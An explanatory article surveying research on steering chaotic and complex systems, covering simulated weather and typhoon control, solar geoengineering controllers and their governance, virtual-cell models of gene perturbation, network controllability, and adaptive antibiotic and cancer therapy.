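The sensitivity to small changes that limits weather forecasts could also make the weather easier to steer. If small differences in the atmosphere double every day, a push made ten days before a storm has 1,024 times the effect of the same push made on the day. But errors in the planner's estimate of the atmosphere's state grow by the same factor and can outweigh the effect of a single small push, so the planner would have to keep measuring and pushing.

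In *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, Miyoshi and Sun (2022) devised a way to test this on a computer. One run of a simulator stands in for nature, and the controller receives only noisy measurements of it. The controller uses these measurements to make forecasts and decide on pushes, which the researchers apply to the "nature" run.

Their first test used three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963. A plot of the solution looks like a butterfly, and the state circles one wing for a while before switching unpredictably to the other. The controller had to keep the state on one wing. After each measurement it ran three slightly different forecasts, and if any switched wings, it compared that forecast with one that stayed. It used the difference between the two to choose which way to push the state.

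Pushes of about 3% of the typical measurement error were enough, even when they acted on only one of the three variables. Random pushes of limited size did not work well, and neither did forecasts that didn't look far enough ahead. The 3% figure makes the intervention seem smaller than it was, because the controller could push at seven of every eight time steps, and a push only slightly larger than the minimum was about 9% of the distance the state moved in one step.

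Later experiments used more realistic systems. Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023), in *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, prevented extreme values in a larger set of equations, although the controller could measure only part of the state. Terasaki and Miyoshi (2022), in *Control simulation experiment for a typhoon case*, used a global weather model and weakened a simulated typhoon before it reached Japan. They changed only the wind in the model's lowest layer, and only by removing energy, because adding energy to a real storm would be harder.

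In the most detailed test, Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, let a controller remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air in an idealised tropical cyclone once an hour for three days. This worked best about 250 km from the centre, where drier air weakened the thunderstorms around the eye. According to the University of Osaka's *Exploring the feasibility of typhoon control through collaboration between meteorologists and control* (2026), removing less than 1% of that layer's original vapour raised the central pressure by about 3 hectopascals and cut the maximum wind by about 5 metres a second.

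That is still a large intervention. Sawada and colleagues estimate that it corresponds to cutting evaporation from the sea surface by 25–50% in the treated places. Each hour's treatment might cover less than 1,000 square kilometres, compared with about 100,000 in an earlier proposal to cool the ocean, but the treated area would keep moving with the storm. When the researchers limited the pushes to the fewest places, the storm did not weaken.

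The pushes may have been large partly because the controller looked only one hour ahead, which gave chaos little time to magnify their effects. Sawada had introduced the method in *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024), where tests on simple equations showed that shorter forecasts required larger pushes.

The assumptions about measurement were also generous. Every hour, the controller received wind, humidity and temperature readings from every second grid point in each direction, a total of a million locations in a region 2,000 km across. The wind readings had a typical error of just 0.1 metres a second. The controller also used the simulator that represented the real atmosphere, so its model had none of the errors that a real storm would expose. The University of Tokyo (2026) cautions that the results do not directly show that anyone could modify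 a real typhoon.

Attempts to modify real storms have had discouraging results. In Project Stormfury, which ran from 1962 to 1981, American aircraft dropped silver iodide into hurricanes to weaken them, but researchers never established a reliable effect. They could not compare a treated hurricane with the same hurricane left alone, as they could in a simulation.

None of these control experiments used an AI weather model, but AI could speed up the search for useful pushes. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) describes searching for ways to reduce rainfall inside AI weather models, which are fast enough for many trials. Japan's Moonshot programme, which aims to make heavy rain less intense by 2050, is also developing a fast regional AI model for this purpose. In JST's *Artificial generation of upstream maritime heavy rains* (2026), the programme's researchers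 report progress on two weaknesses: small differences between forecasts grow too slowly, and extreme rain is underestimated.

Both weaknesses matter more for steering than for forecasting. A model in which small disturbances grow too slowly will wrongly predict the effects of a small push, including its side effects. A search can also find pushes that work only in one model, just as the adjusted starting states that helped GraphCast lost most of their benefit in Pangu-Weather. Requiring a push to work in two different models would be a sensible check, but it would miss errors that the models share.

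Even if a method worked, people would still have to decide what to use it for. Miyoshi and Sun envisage temporary changes within the weather's natural range, such as moving extreme rain away from a place where it would cause a disaster, rather than lasting changes such as cooling the planet. They call for social, ethical and legal agreement before any real use. Rain diverted from one town may flood another, whose residents could not rerun the storm to find out whether the intervention caused the flood.

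## Solar geoengineering: steering the global climate

Climate is the average of weather over decades, and it depends mainly on the balance between the sunlight the Earth absorbs and the heat it gives off. Solar geoengineering would shift this balance and cool the planet by reflecting a little more sunlight into space, which would not require forecasting particular storms. In the best-understood method, stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 km up. The gas would turn into an aerosol, a haze of tiny droplets that reflect light.

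Large volcanic eruptions do the same thing. Mount Pinatubo cooled the Earth's surface by 0.2–0.6°C in the year after it erupted in 1991, according to *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (Poulin, 2026). Nobody has yet injected enough material to cool the planet measurably, so almost all the evidence on how to steer the climate this way comes from simulations.

### Few levers and a slow response

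Winds spread the droplets around the globe, so the planner's main choices are how much to inject and at which latitudes. It could not cool India without affecting the rest of the tropics. The droplets stay up for only one to two years (*Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning*, 2019), so someone has to keep replacing them. Larger doses also produce less cooling per tonne. In simulations from *Exploring divergent long-term stratospheric aerosol injection scenarios* (Lee, Tilmes and Bednarz, 2026), each 1°C of cooling took about 9.5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year in the first 50 years and 13.4 million a century later, when the doses were much larger.

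The oceans store so much heat that temperatures take years or decades to respond fully to a change in the dose, and natural variation from year to year can hide the effect. A planner that reacted strongly to every warm year would risk causing larger and larger temperature swings, because its corrections would take effect late.

The goals of restoring temperature and restoring rainfall conflict. Warming increases rainfall, but carbon dioxide (CO2) also makes the atmosphere more stable, which holds rainfall back. Reflecting sunlight removes the warming but not this added stability. In the simulations by Lee and colleagues, greenhouse warming of 5.1°C raised average rainfall from 2.91 to 3.14 millimetres a day. Injections that cancelled the warming reduced it to about 2.74, well below its original level. If both temperature and rainfall respond in proportion to the dose, about 57% of the dose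 would have restored average rainfall but left 2.2°C of warming. Choosing the injection latitudes carefully can improve the regional pattern, but no simulation has restored both temperature and rainfall everywhere.

### The standard controllers

Most simulations that adjust the dose automatically use linear controllers. To hold the global average temperature at a target, a controller of this kind sets the dose in year t by a rule such as

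q(t) = ct + k₁e(t) + k₂[e(1) + e(2) + … + e(t)],

where e is the number of degrees above the target. The term ct is an advance estimate of the dose needed as CO2 rises. The k₁ term corrects this year's error. The k₂ term adds up past errors, so even a small miss will eventually produce a large correction if it persists. Designers choose the three constants from test runs of the climate model.

A widely used controller manages three things: the global average temperature, the temperature difference between the two hemispheres, and the difference between the equator and the poles. It sets the total dose at two injection sites, at 15° north and south, then shifts some of it towards one hemisphere if that side is too warm, and moves some out to sites at 30° north and south if the poles need more cooling. Nobody has used such a controller for more than three goals at once, according to *Solar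 Geoengineering Strategies Based on Reinforcement Learning* (Quan, Koll and colleagues, 2025). Engineers have to work out by hand how the goals interact, which gets harder with each added goal.

Meeting all three temperature goals still leaves much of the climate undetermined. Lee and colleagues ran two 150-year simulations with the same temperature targets and injection sites. In one, the controller had advance estimates for all three goals; in the other, only for the global average. The controller with three estimates injected mostly at 15° south, and the Atlantic current that carries warm water northwards kept weakening. The other controller ended up injecting mostly at 30° north and south, and the current kept its strength.

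Each outcome tends to reinforce itself. A weaker current brings less heat to the north, so the controller puts more of the dose in the south, where it does less to protect the current. The two controllers met the same targets, but only one left the North Atlantic substantially colder. Lee and colleagues ran each simulation just once, so they cannot say how often a small change in the controller would have such a large effect.

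### Training a neural network to choose the dose

Reinforcement learning could in principle handle many goals, because designers only have to combine them into one score. In *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem*, Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold (2019) proposed training a program to choose a yearly dose for each of 73 latitude bands. With ten possible doses per band, the program would have 10⁷³ options every year. Simulating a single year in HadCM3, an older British climate model, took about 15 hours on one processor thread. They therefore planned to train the program in a fast emulator and then check its strategies in HadCM3 or other climate models. They did not yet have a trained controller to test.

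Quan and colleagues carried out the first such training, in a simplified climate model with a coarse grid of 32 by 64 points. The model's ocean was a single layer of water that stored heat but had no currents. In every run, CO2 doubled instantly from 390 to 780 parts per million. Without aerosol, this warmed the model by 2.67°C over 30 years, on top of the 1°C of warming it started with.

Once a month, a neural network received maps of how far the climate had departed from its starting condition. It then set the aerosol concentration at seven latitudes. Its objective combined temperature with precipitation minus evaporation, which measures how much water is left for soils and rivers. If D is the average size of the temperature changes and W is the same for precipitation minus evaporation, the score for each month was

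r = −√[(D/D₂)² + (W/W₂)²],

where D₂ and W₂ are the changes caused by doubled CO2 with no aerosol. A perfect match with the starting climate scores 0, and no improvement at all scores −1.41.

Each training episode lasted 30 simulated years, after which the researchers reset the model. The network's total score rose from −400 before training to −99 after 34 episodes. The best uniform, constant layer of aerosol scored −124. Averaged over the 360 months, the network scored −0.28 a month and the constant layer −0.34.

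The score used five-year averages because, with monthly figures, the network could have improved its score by suppressing natural variation so that no year was unusually warm or wet, which was not the aim. The averages prevented large changes of this kind, but the trained network still suppressed natural variation slightly. It scored a little better than the same climate model did with no extra CO2 and no aerosol, so most of the remaining −99 reflects natural variation, and a better controller could have gained little on this task.

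Quan and colleagues gave the network two more tasks, in which injection began only after another 1.5°C of warming, about five years after CO2 doubled. The network beat the best constant layer in all three tasks.

| Task | What the network did | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the starting climate | Held the aerosol at about 30 milligrams per square metre | Very little |
| Restore the starting climate after a late start | Began near 45 milligrams and fell to about 30 within ten years | Little |
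| Restore temperature in the tropics only, after a late start | Also began high and then cut back, using less aerosol overall | Considerable |

A simple energy-balance equation explains the large early dose. Let x be the warming above the target, F the heating from CO2, G the cooling from aerosol, C the heat capacity of the climate, and b the extra heat that the Earth loses for each degree of warming. Then

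C·dx/dt = F − G − bx.

If x is zero at the start, setting G equal to F keeps it there. If the planet has already warmed by x₀, the same dose only lets the warming fade as x₀·exp(−bt/C), which is slow because C is large. Adding an extra push g brings the planet to its target after a time

t = (C/b)·ln(1 + bx₀/g).

With g = bx₀, this is 0.69C/b. Without the extra push, half of the warming would remain at that point.

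The network found this strategy without being given the equation, and *Kicking the Can Down the Road* (2024) had already identified the same incentive. The result is worrying for anyone who sees geoengineering as a last resort in an emergency, because a late start favours the heaviest dose at the beginning, when planners know least about its effects. Brainard's argument implies that they should instead use small doses until they understand those effects better.

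Quan and colleagues compared the network only with a constant aerosol layer, so the experiment does not show that reinforcement learning beats the best linear controllers. They also tested the network on the same sudden doubling of CO2 used in training. The aerosol appeared wherever the network put it, whereas real winds would carry it elsewhere. Because the model's ocean had no currents, the network could not have disrupted the Atlantic current as one of the linear controllers did. Repeating the training in a modern climate model might take 3,000 simulated years, or about two months on 2,000 processors.

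A more recent experiment included a linear baseline, but it was a fixed plan, not a feedback controller. In *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*, Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026) warmed the sea surface by 4°C in a simplified model and had a program cool it again in five latitude bands. The program could calculate how each band affected the score instead of learning by trial and error. Chaos made these calculations unreliable beyond about two weeks, so the program planned eight days at a time. It removed 92% of the warming over land and restored temperature and rainfall better than the linear plan, which used less cooling. But holding each band at its average setting worked equally well, so the regular adjustments added no measurable benefit.

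The choice of objective mattered more. When the program had to restore only the average land temperature, it removed 93% of the warming but concentrated the cooling at the equator and dried out the tropical rain belt. When it had to match the whole map of land temperatures, rainfall largely recovered too. However, the experiment warmed and cooled the sea directly, with no aerosol or extra CO2, so the conflict between temperature and rainfall did not arise. This makes the recovery in rainfall less encouraging.

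### A strategy tuned to the wrong planet

Climate models give different results for the best way to inject aerosols. In *Comparing stratospheric aerosol injection strategy optimization in CESM and UKESM*, Brody, MacMartin and colleagues (2026) searched for the best mix of injection latitudes in an American climate model and a British one. The best mix was mainly low-latitude injection in the American model and mainly high-latitude injection in the British one. The main reason was that the models simulate different regional patterns of greenhouse warming, while differences in their responses to the aerosol mattered less.

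A planner trained in either model could therefore be confidently wrong about the real planet. Brody and colleagues found that injecting at 15° and 60° in both hemispheres worked reasonably well in both models. Williams recommends this sort of compromise for monetary policy.

Dubey and colleagues had more success when they replayed their strategy in two AI emulators, where it still beat uniform cooling. But both emulators had problems. When the sea warmed by 4°C, land warmed by only 1.8°C in LUCIE, an emulator trained on past weather, compared with 3.8°C in the physics-based model. NeuralGCM, which combines physics with machine learning, became unstable after about a year. In *AI for Safe Climate Cooling*, Roesch, Bommer and colleagues (2026) plan to adapt NeuralGCM to assess the regional risks of geoengineering, which could be useful long before people trust AI to choose a dose.

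### One planet and no second run

Brody and colleagues expect the uncertainty about the best strategy to shrink once injection begins, but a planner would learn slowly. The network trained by Quan and colleagues needed 34 episodes, or 1,020 simulated years, and each episode started from the same climate. The real climate cannot be reset, and people would have to live through the planner's mistakes.

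A small trial would be safer, but natural variation would largely hide its effects on the global climate. Even at full scale, the effects would take years to identify. In *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*, Petchetti and Visioni (2026) trained a program to identify which of five injection strategies was in use, based on yearly averages of temperature, rainfall and sea ice. The data came from existing simulations in which all five strategies had the same global temperature target. The program became reliable only 8–14 years after injection began, and at best it was right 87% of the time (guessing would give 20%). Regional rainfall alone was not a statistically reliable guide. Detecting that someone is injecting at all is easier, and took about five years in an earlier study with the same climate model.

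Blaming injection for a particular drought would be harder still. Droughts also happen without injection, so investigators would have to compare the actual season with one without injection, which they could only simulate. Lazard (2026) notes in *Planetary Power* that, for some regions, models disagree even about whether rainfall would rise or fall. At best, investigators could estimate how much injection had changed the odds of a drought. A country with failed harvests might not accept that estimate, especially from the people running the programme.

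Stopping suddenly would also be dangerous. The droplets would be gone within a couple of years, but much of the CO2 would stay in the air for centuries, so the warming they had masked would arrive quickly. In the model used by Quan and colleagues, the planet warmed by about 1.5°C in the first five years after CO2 doubled with no aerosol, about as much as Earth has warmed since pre-industrial times. This is a rough guide to what would happen if a programme offsetting the same increase in CO2 ended suddenly.

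Phasing out the injections over decades would avoid the shock, but the warming would still return unless people had removed enough CO2 in the meantime. After a sudden stop, other countries could resume the injections, since the droplets would take months to fall out, but a war or economic collapse might stop them too. Staff at Google's data centres can switch off the AI and return to the older controls, whereas a climate programme would need a way to replace a faulty AI planner while the aircraft kept flying, perhaps at the previous year's dose.

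### Who sets the thermostat

Someone would have to choose the target temperature and decide whose climate counts. Quan and colleagues averaged changes by area, so a change over empty ocean counted as much as one over crowded farmland at the same latitude. Their third task left out everyone outside the tropics. Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold instead proposed scoring each year by the place with the largest combined change in temperature and rainfall. This would protect the worst-hit region, but it could rule out a plan that helped billions of people because of its effect on one thinly populated area.

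Separate planners could also work against each other. Suppose one country wants to hold warming at 1.0°C and another at 1.5°C, and each runs its own controller. Whenever warming is between the two targets, the first country injects more aerosol into the stratosphere and the second injects less. Eventually the first country supplies all the aerosol and warming is held at 1.0°C. The second country has few ways to respond, because it cannot remove the aerosol.

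Injection is cheap enough to make unilateral action a concern. Poulin cites cost estimates from $500 million a decade to $2.5 billion a year, although some researchers think it would take two decades to build the necessary aircraft and other infrastructure. Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold think that a wealthy country could act alone, but the researcher featured in the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) thinks it unlikely that rogue players could seize control of the global temperature.

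A role-playing exercise in London suggests that agreement would be difficult. According to chip.pl's *Chcieli przetestować sposób na ochłodzenie Ziemi* (2026), the participants included scientists, military officers and former officials. The teams playing the United States and China refused any rules that might limit their own research or give the other side an advantage. Some delegations left convinced, in some cases wrongly, that their rivals had secret programmes. News of climate disasters did little to change the teams' positions, and three rounds of talks ended without an agreement. One game cannot show how likely such a dispute is, but it shows how one could start before anyone injects material into the atmosphere.

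### Rules in 2026, and whether to allow research

No treaty sets rules for who may cool the planet or by how much. Campaigners such as Ciel Voilé, in *Géo-ingénierie marine* (2026), point to a long-standing de facto moratorium under the UN Convention on Biological Diversity. However, the moratorium is not legally binding, and the United States never ratified the convention. Governments have proposed two resolutions on the subject at the UN Environment Assembly but adopted neither. In September 2026, the UN Environment Programme concluded that the evidence does not support solar geoengineering as a viable response to climate change, according to Mathur's *Why blocking sunlight to cool Earth is becoming a global policy concern* (2026). The European Union is offering €35 million for research into detecting such interventions and tracing them to their source.

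American federal rules do not ban injection, but a regulation that the activist Roguski quotes in *Defend Your Right To Natural Sunshine* requires people to report it as a form of weather modification. Tennessee and Florida have banned deployment, and legislators have proposed more than 44 state-level bans on geoengineering or weather control, some of which confuse geoengineering with the "chemtrails" conspiracy theory. The best-known private effort is Make Sunsets, a start-up that sells "cooling credits". It told the federal environmental regulator in 2025 that its balloons had released about 0.1 tonnes of sulphur dioxide, roughly a hundred-millionth of the yearly dose for 1°C of cooling.

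Funding for solar geoengineering research is growing. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has committed £57 million, some of it for small outdoor experiments, and the start-up Stardust Solutions has raised $60 million. Public opposition has stopped other projects, including a Harvard experiment that researchers abandoned in 2024.

Supporters of research argue that emission cuts may come too slowly to prevent severe harm, especially in poor countries that did little to cause the problem. David Keith, a geophysicist at the University of Chicago, says that 25 years of study have found no "showstopper" risks, as the publisher Frontiers reported in *Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026). Keith thinks the harms of small amounts of geoengineering, balanced between the hemispheres, look small compared with the benefits. He acknowledges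 legitimate concerns about governance.

Supporters of a ban answer that some of the most important evidence would come only from deployment. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) describes an analysis by legal, social and natural scientists who oppose development, outdoor experiments and deployment. They argue that any programme large enough to reveal the risks would expose people and ecosystems to them. They say it would also make continued emissions easier to defend, let the oceans keep acidifying and commit later generations to continuing the injections. The campaign for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement seeks a similar commitment from governments.

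Supporters of a ban have a good argument, because climate models still differ on something as basic as where to inject. But a ban also carries the risk that governments might keep to it until an emergency and then abandon it. They would then be starting late, which favours a heavy first dose, and with less research to guide them. Whatever governments decide about outdoor experiments, they have good reason to improve climate models and measurements, since even under a ban they would need some way to detect a country that breaks it.

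## Cells, infections and tumours

Biologists, unlike climate planners, can repeat their experiments. A dish holds millions of nearly identical cells, so a researcher can treat one batch, leave another alone and compare them a few days later. But human DNA has about 20,000 genes that carry instructions for making proteins, which gives about 200 million possible pairs. Nobody can test every pair in every type of cell, so researchers want a model that predicts the results of experiments they have not run.

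### What a virtual cell has to predict

A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA. Sequencing machines can count the RNA copies of thousands of genes at once, and biologists call the count for each gene its expression. A "virtual cell" is a model that predicts how expression changes after an intervention. In a typical test, biologists switch off one gene in real cells, and the model has to predict how the expression of all the other genes changed.

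Many virtual cells are foundation models, large neural networks that developers train on data from millions of cells and then adapt to particular tasks. Most of those cells were undisturbed, so the data mainly show which genes' activity rises and falls together. This can happen to two genes because a third drives both. In that case, the activity of one helps forecast the activity of the other, but switching one off would leave the other unchanged.

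In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five foundation models and two other deep learning models. Their first dataset came from K562 human leukaemia cells, in which biologists had boosted 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for the other 62.

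One baseline simply added the two separate effects. If y₀ is a gene's normal expression on a logarithmic scale, and y_A and y_B are its values after boosting gene A or gene B alone, the prediction for boosting both is

y_A + y_B − y₀.

The researchers measured error as the square root of the total squared difference between predicted and observed expression across the 1,000 most highly expressed genes. Every deep learning model had a substantially larger error than the simple sum it was compared with.

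Adding the separate effects of two genes misses cases in which the genes together do more or less than that sum. There were 5,035 of these interactions among 124,000 possibilities. A good model should have found them, but no model did better at this than a baseline that predicted no change. That baseline implies an interaction wherever the separate effects add up to a large total, and it is often right because the most common interaction is a combined effect smaller than the sum.

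A further test had the models predict the effects of switching off genes that had not been switched off in the training data. The baseline prediction for every gene was the average result of all the interventions in that data. No deep learning model consistently beat it. A simple linear model trained on interventions in a different cell line performed best. Pretraining on large collections of cells without interventions added little. Luo and colleagues similarly found that records from a cooling plant controller that rarely varied its settings were of little use for choosing new settings.

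Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines. But simple averages also did about as well as established models on *Systema*, a benchmark with ten datasets. An average is hard to beat because cells respond to many different disturbances in similar ways, for instance with a general stress reaction.

### The evidence from 2026

Some models now do better. Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*, tested more than 600 models, including some from their own company, GenBio AI. They too saw no clear benefit on the K562 gene-pair dataset. But on a larger dataset, with about 2,000 interventions in each of four cell lines, some models clearly beat the simple baselines. In K562 cells, the best model closed 77% of the gap between predicting the training average and the best performance that experimental noise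 allows.

The best model, however, represented each gene by its place in a network of known protein interactions rather than learning mainly from cells. It predicted a gene's effect by averaging the measured effects of the most similar genes. Models trained on gene expression did worse, although some still beat the baselines. For unfamiliar drugs, no model convincingly improved predictions of how much gene expression changed.

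Researchers disagree about how to score the models. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* attributes most of the poor results to the measures researchers used. In *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026) found that precision, a common measure, was especially unstable. The winning method changed in 86.7% of comparisons when they raised the number of genes counted from 50 to as many as 4,000.

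Part of the trouble was a statistical error. Many models predict a single profile for each intervention. The scoring software copies that profile to match the number of real cells, then treats each copy as separate evidence. With 100 copies and 100 control cells, this makes the test statistic about 7.6 times too large. After Panagopoulos and colleagues limited the effect of this error, the best method overall was a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that used a standard catalogue of what each gene does.

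The strongest evidence for a large model comes from *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026), released on 1 December 2026. It describes a Google DeepMind foundation model that predicts only how a response differs from the average response. Over 32 tests, the model recovered 49% of the signal that could be predicted given the experimental noise. Using the average response as the prediction recovered 33%, and the best earlier model of similar breadth recovered 31%.

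A planner would often need predictions for unfamiliar cells, because no patient's tumour exactly matches the cells in the training data. *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six predictors and three baselines on cancer cell lines chosen to be unlike those used in training. The overlap between the 50 genes that the models ranked as most affected and the actual top 50 was 21% lower than with randomly chosen cell lines. The correlation between predicted and observed changes was only 3% lower, so anyone who looked at correlation alone would have missed most of the decline.

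The results for unfamiliar drugs are more worrying for steering. Two models predicted the direction of change correctly for about 81% of the affected genes, but predicted changes less than 30% as large as the real ones. A third model got the overall size about right, but its predictions of direction were correct only 49% of the time, no better than chance.

The earlier queue calculation shows why this matters. If a planner tried to remove an error in one step but estimated its intervention to be only 30% as strong as it really is, it would apply about 3.3 times the correct amount. The effective K would be 3.3, and the error would grow even with fresh measurements. If the planner had the direction of the effect wrong, the error would grow at any strength.

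In *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes*, Alwani and Wang asked whether the predictions of virtual cell models reveal which genes control which. They fed the output of four models into algorithms that infer causal links, then compared the links with those found in real experiments. The three older models did not significantly beat a linear regression trained only on undisturbed cells. STATE, a 2025 model from the Arc Institute, did beat it, scoring 0.462 on a scale where 1 means finding every real link and no false ones. Alwani and Wang report that it still missed more than half of the real links.

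Links inside the foundation models are also poor predictors of what happens when real genes are switched off. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) found that these links gave the right direction of effect 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Such models can still be useful for choosing experiments, because researchers can catch the models' mistakes in the laboratory. CAR T cells are immune cells engineered to attack cancer cells with a particular marker on their surface, but some tumours show too little of the marker. To help CAR T cells attack thyroid cancer, Wang and colleagues used a model to search nearly 20,000 genes and 15,000 compounds for ways to raise the marker GPNMB. The search took over a million simulated experiments, according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *CellGemma*.

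In tests on cancer cells in a dish, several of the compounds the AI suggested raised levels of the marker and helped the CAR T cells kill them. The effects varied between cell lines, and nobody has yet tried the combination in a patient based on these results.

### How many levers a cell needs

Even a perfect model of a cell would not provide the levers to control it. Liu, Slotine and Barabási, in *Controllability of complex networks* (2011), worked out how to count the levers needed from a map of which parts affect which. They began with a linear model,

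dx/dt = Ax + Bu,

where x lists the states of N parts, A holds the strengths of their effects on one another, u is the planner's inputs, and B specifies which parts those inputs drive. A standard theorem says that the planner has full control if the matrix (B, AB, A²B, …, A^(N−1)B) has rank N. In other words, the inputs must be able to push the state in N independent directions, either directly or through chains of effects.

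For most real networks nobody knows the numbers in A. But a network that passes the test for one set of strengths passes it for almost all of them, apart from exact coincidences, so the map alone is enough to tell whether the network can be controlled. Liu and colleagues called this property structural controllability.

A planner can count the levers by choosing as many links as possible such that no two start at the same part or end at the same part. Any part that no chosen link points to is a "driver node" and needs its own input. In a chain of four parts, all three links can be chosen, so only the first part needs an input. If one hub instead affects three other parts, all three links start at the hub, so only one can be chosen. The hub and two of the other parts then need inputs, for a total of three.

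Liu and colleagues applied this count to dozens of real networks, including these:

| Network | Parts | Share that need their own input |
|---|---|---|
| Gene regulation in yeast | 4,441 | 96.5% |
| Gene regulation in the bacterium *E. coli* | 1,550 | 89.1% |
| Texas power grid | 4,889 | 32.5% |
| Nerve cells of a roundworm | 297 | 16.5% |
| People in a manufacturing company | 77 | 1.3% |

For gene networks as a group, the figure was about 80%. *Controllability of the gene regulatory network in zebrafish embryogenesis* found similarly high shares in fish embryos. The last row of the table is a reason to be wary of taking these results literally, because it implies that a planner could steer all 77 people through just one of them. A literal reading of the gene network results would make cells almost impossible to control.

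The biologists Müller and Schuppert (2011) quickly objected in *Few inputs can reprogram biological networks*, pointing out that laboratories had already turned one type of cell into another by activating one to five genes out of about 30,000. Liu and colleagues replied that this was a more modest kind of control. They had counted the inputs needed to drive the network from any state to any other, including combinations of gene activity that no living cell would show. A stem cell or a heart cell is a stable state, and once the planner has pushed a cell close enough to it, the cell's own regulation brings it to that state.

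They also conceded that their gene maps were missing most of the links. In a random network where parts have k links on average, the share of driver nodes is roughly e^(−k/2). Ten times as many links would therefore raise the share to its tenth power, which would reduce 80% to about 11%.

The count depends just as much on what each part does by itself. *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks* (2011) argues that under more general assumptions a single input is always enough. Proteins break down over time, for instance, so the amount of a protein affects its own rate of change. On the map this is a link from the part to itself, and if every part has such a link, every part has a chosen link pointing at it. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) used another model and also found that gene networks need few drivers.

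But a small number of inputs can also be misleading, because the count doesn't measure the effort that control takes. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *The paradox of controlling complex networks*, found that networks needing the fewest inputs were often impossible to steer in practice. The effort grows steeply when there are few inputs, because each signal has to travel down a long chain of parts. In chains of more than seven parts, the calculation became so sensitive to tiny errors that ordinary computer arithmetic could not reliably bring the network to its target.

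Chen and colleagues recommend adding a few inputs at well-chosen points to break up the longest chains.

In medicine, the goal should be modest, since a doctor rarely needs to set the activity of every gene. Controlling just one or two variables may be enough to kill an infection or keep a tumour below a certain size, if the timing is right.

### Bacteria and tumours in simulation

Bacteria exposed to an antibiotic make stress proteins that repair the damage, so the survivors of one dose are harder to kill with the next. Pausing the drug lets them become vulnerable again, but it also lets them multiply. Kratz, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement learning for adaptive control of phenotypically heterogeneous bacterial populations*, trained a program to choose when to pause the drug.

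The program received only the population's growth rate and a record of its own recent actions, with no data on the stress proteins. Its objective was to reduce growth, with a large reward for extinction. When it could only switch the antibiotic on and off, it did at least as well as the best fixed schedule of pulses.

Controlling the nutrients as well as the drug made a bigger difference. The program learned to feed starving bacteria without any drug, wait until growth had made them vulnerable, then cut off the food and apply the antibiotic at the same time. If some survived, it repeated the sequence. It eliminated the bacteria in every trial, whereas a fixed plan that combined the drug with starvation succeeded only sometimes.

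The study used only simulated bacteria. The program learned by interacting with the same model of a cell that the researchers used to test it, so its success is little evidence that the model is accurate. Kratz and colleagues also varied the nutrient patterns and added mutations, and the program coped well until the mutations became extreme. Moving from the simulation to a dish would be fairly easy, since a laboratory can control what bacteria eat. But a doctor can't cut off the food supply of an infection in someone's lung, and feeding the bacteria first could be dangerous.

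Cancer treatment poses a similar problem. A drug that kills or holds back most of a tumour leaves the resistant cells with less competition. Adaptive therapy therefore pauses treatment to keep some sensitive cells alive. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Single-threshold–guided adaptive cancer therapy with partial-cycle treatment*, modelled this for prostate cancer. If S and R are the numbers of sensitive and resistant cells, then

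dS/dt = r₁S(1 − (S + R)/M)(1 − aD) − m₁S,

dR/dt = r₂R(1 − (S + R)/M) − m₂R.

Here M is the largest tumour the body could support, r₁ and r₂ are growth rates, and m₁ and m₂ are death rates. D is 1 when the patient is taking the drug and 0 otherwise, and a is the strength of the drug. The drug appears only in the first equation because in this model it has no effect on resistant cells.

Both kinds of cell compete for the same space. In a tumour at 60% of its maximum size, crowding limits the resistant cells to 40% of their full growth rate. If treatment shrinks the tumour to 20% of the maximum, their growth rate doubles to 80% of the full rate. A cure is impossible in the model, so the aim is to delay the point at which the tumour is 20% larger than at the start.

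Ma and colleagues proposed checking the tumour every 30 days and giving the drug for only part of the month if the tumour was above a threshold. For one patient, the best treatment period was about 19 days. In the simulation, this delayed progression by 402 days compared with treating for the whole month, and by 1,891 days compared with continuous treatment.

They then trained a program by reinforcement learning on the same task. With the same fixed treatment period, the program did about as well as the threshold rule. It could delay progression further when it was free to choose any number of treatment days each month. Most of the benefit therefore came from holding back on treatment, which a doctor could do with a simple rule.

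Ma and colleagues simulated what other treatment schedules would have done for seven men in a clinical trial, using a model that earlier researchers had fitted to the men's blood tests. They tuned the threshold rule to each tumour using all of its values in the model, including the initial number of resistant cells, which a doctor would have to estimate.

The program's objective also contained a judgement about what patients want. The program received 0.1 points for each day of survival and another 0.05 for each day without treatment. The researchers chose these weights by rule of thumb, and a patient who suffers badly from side effects might choose different ones.

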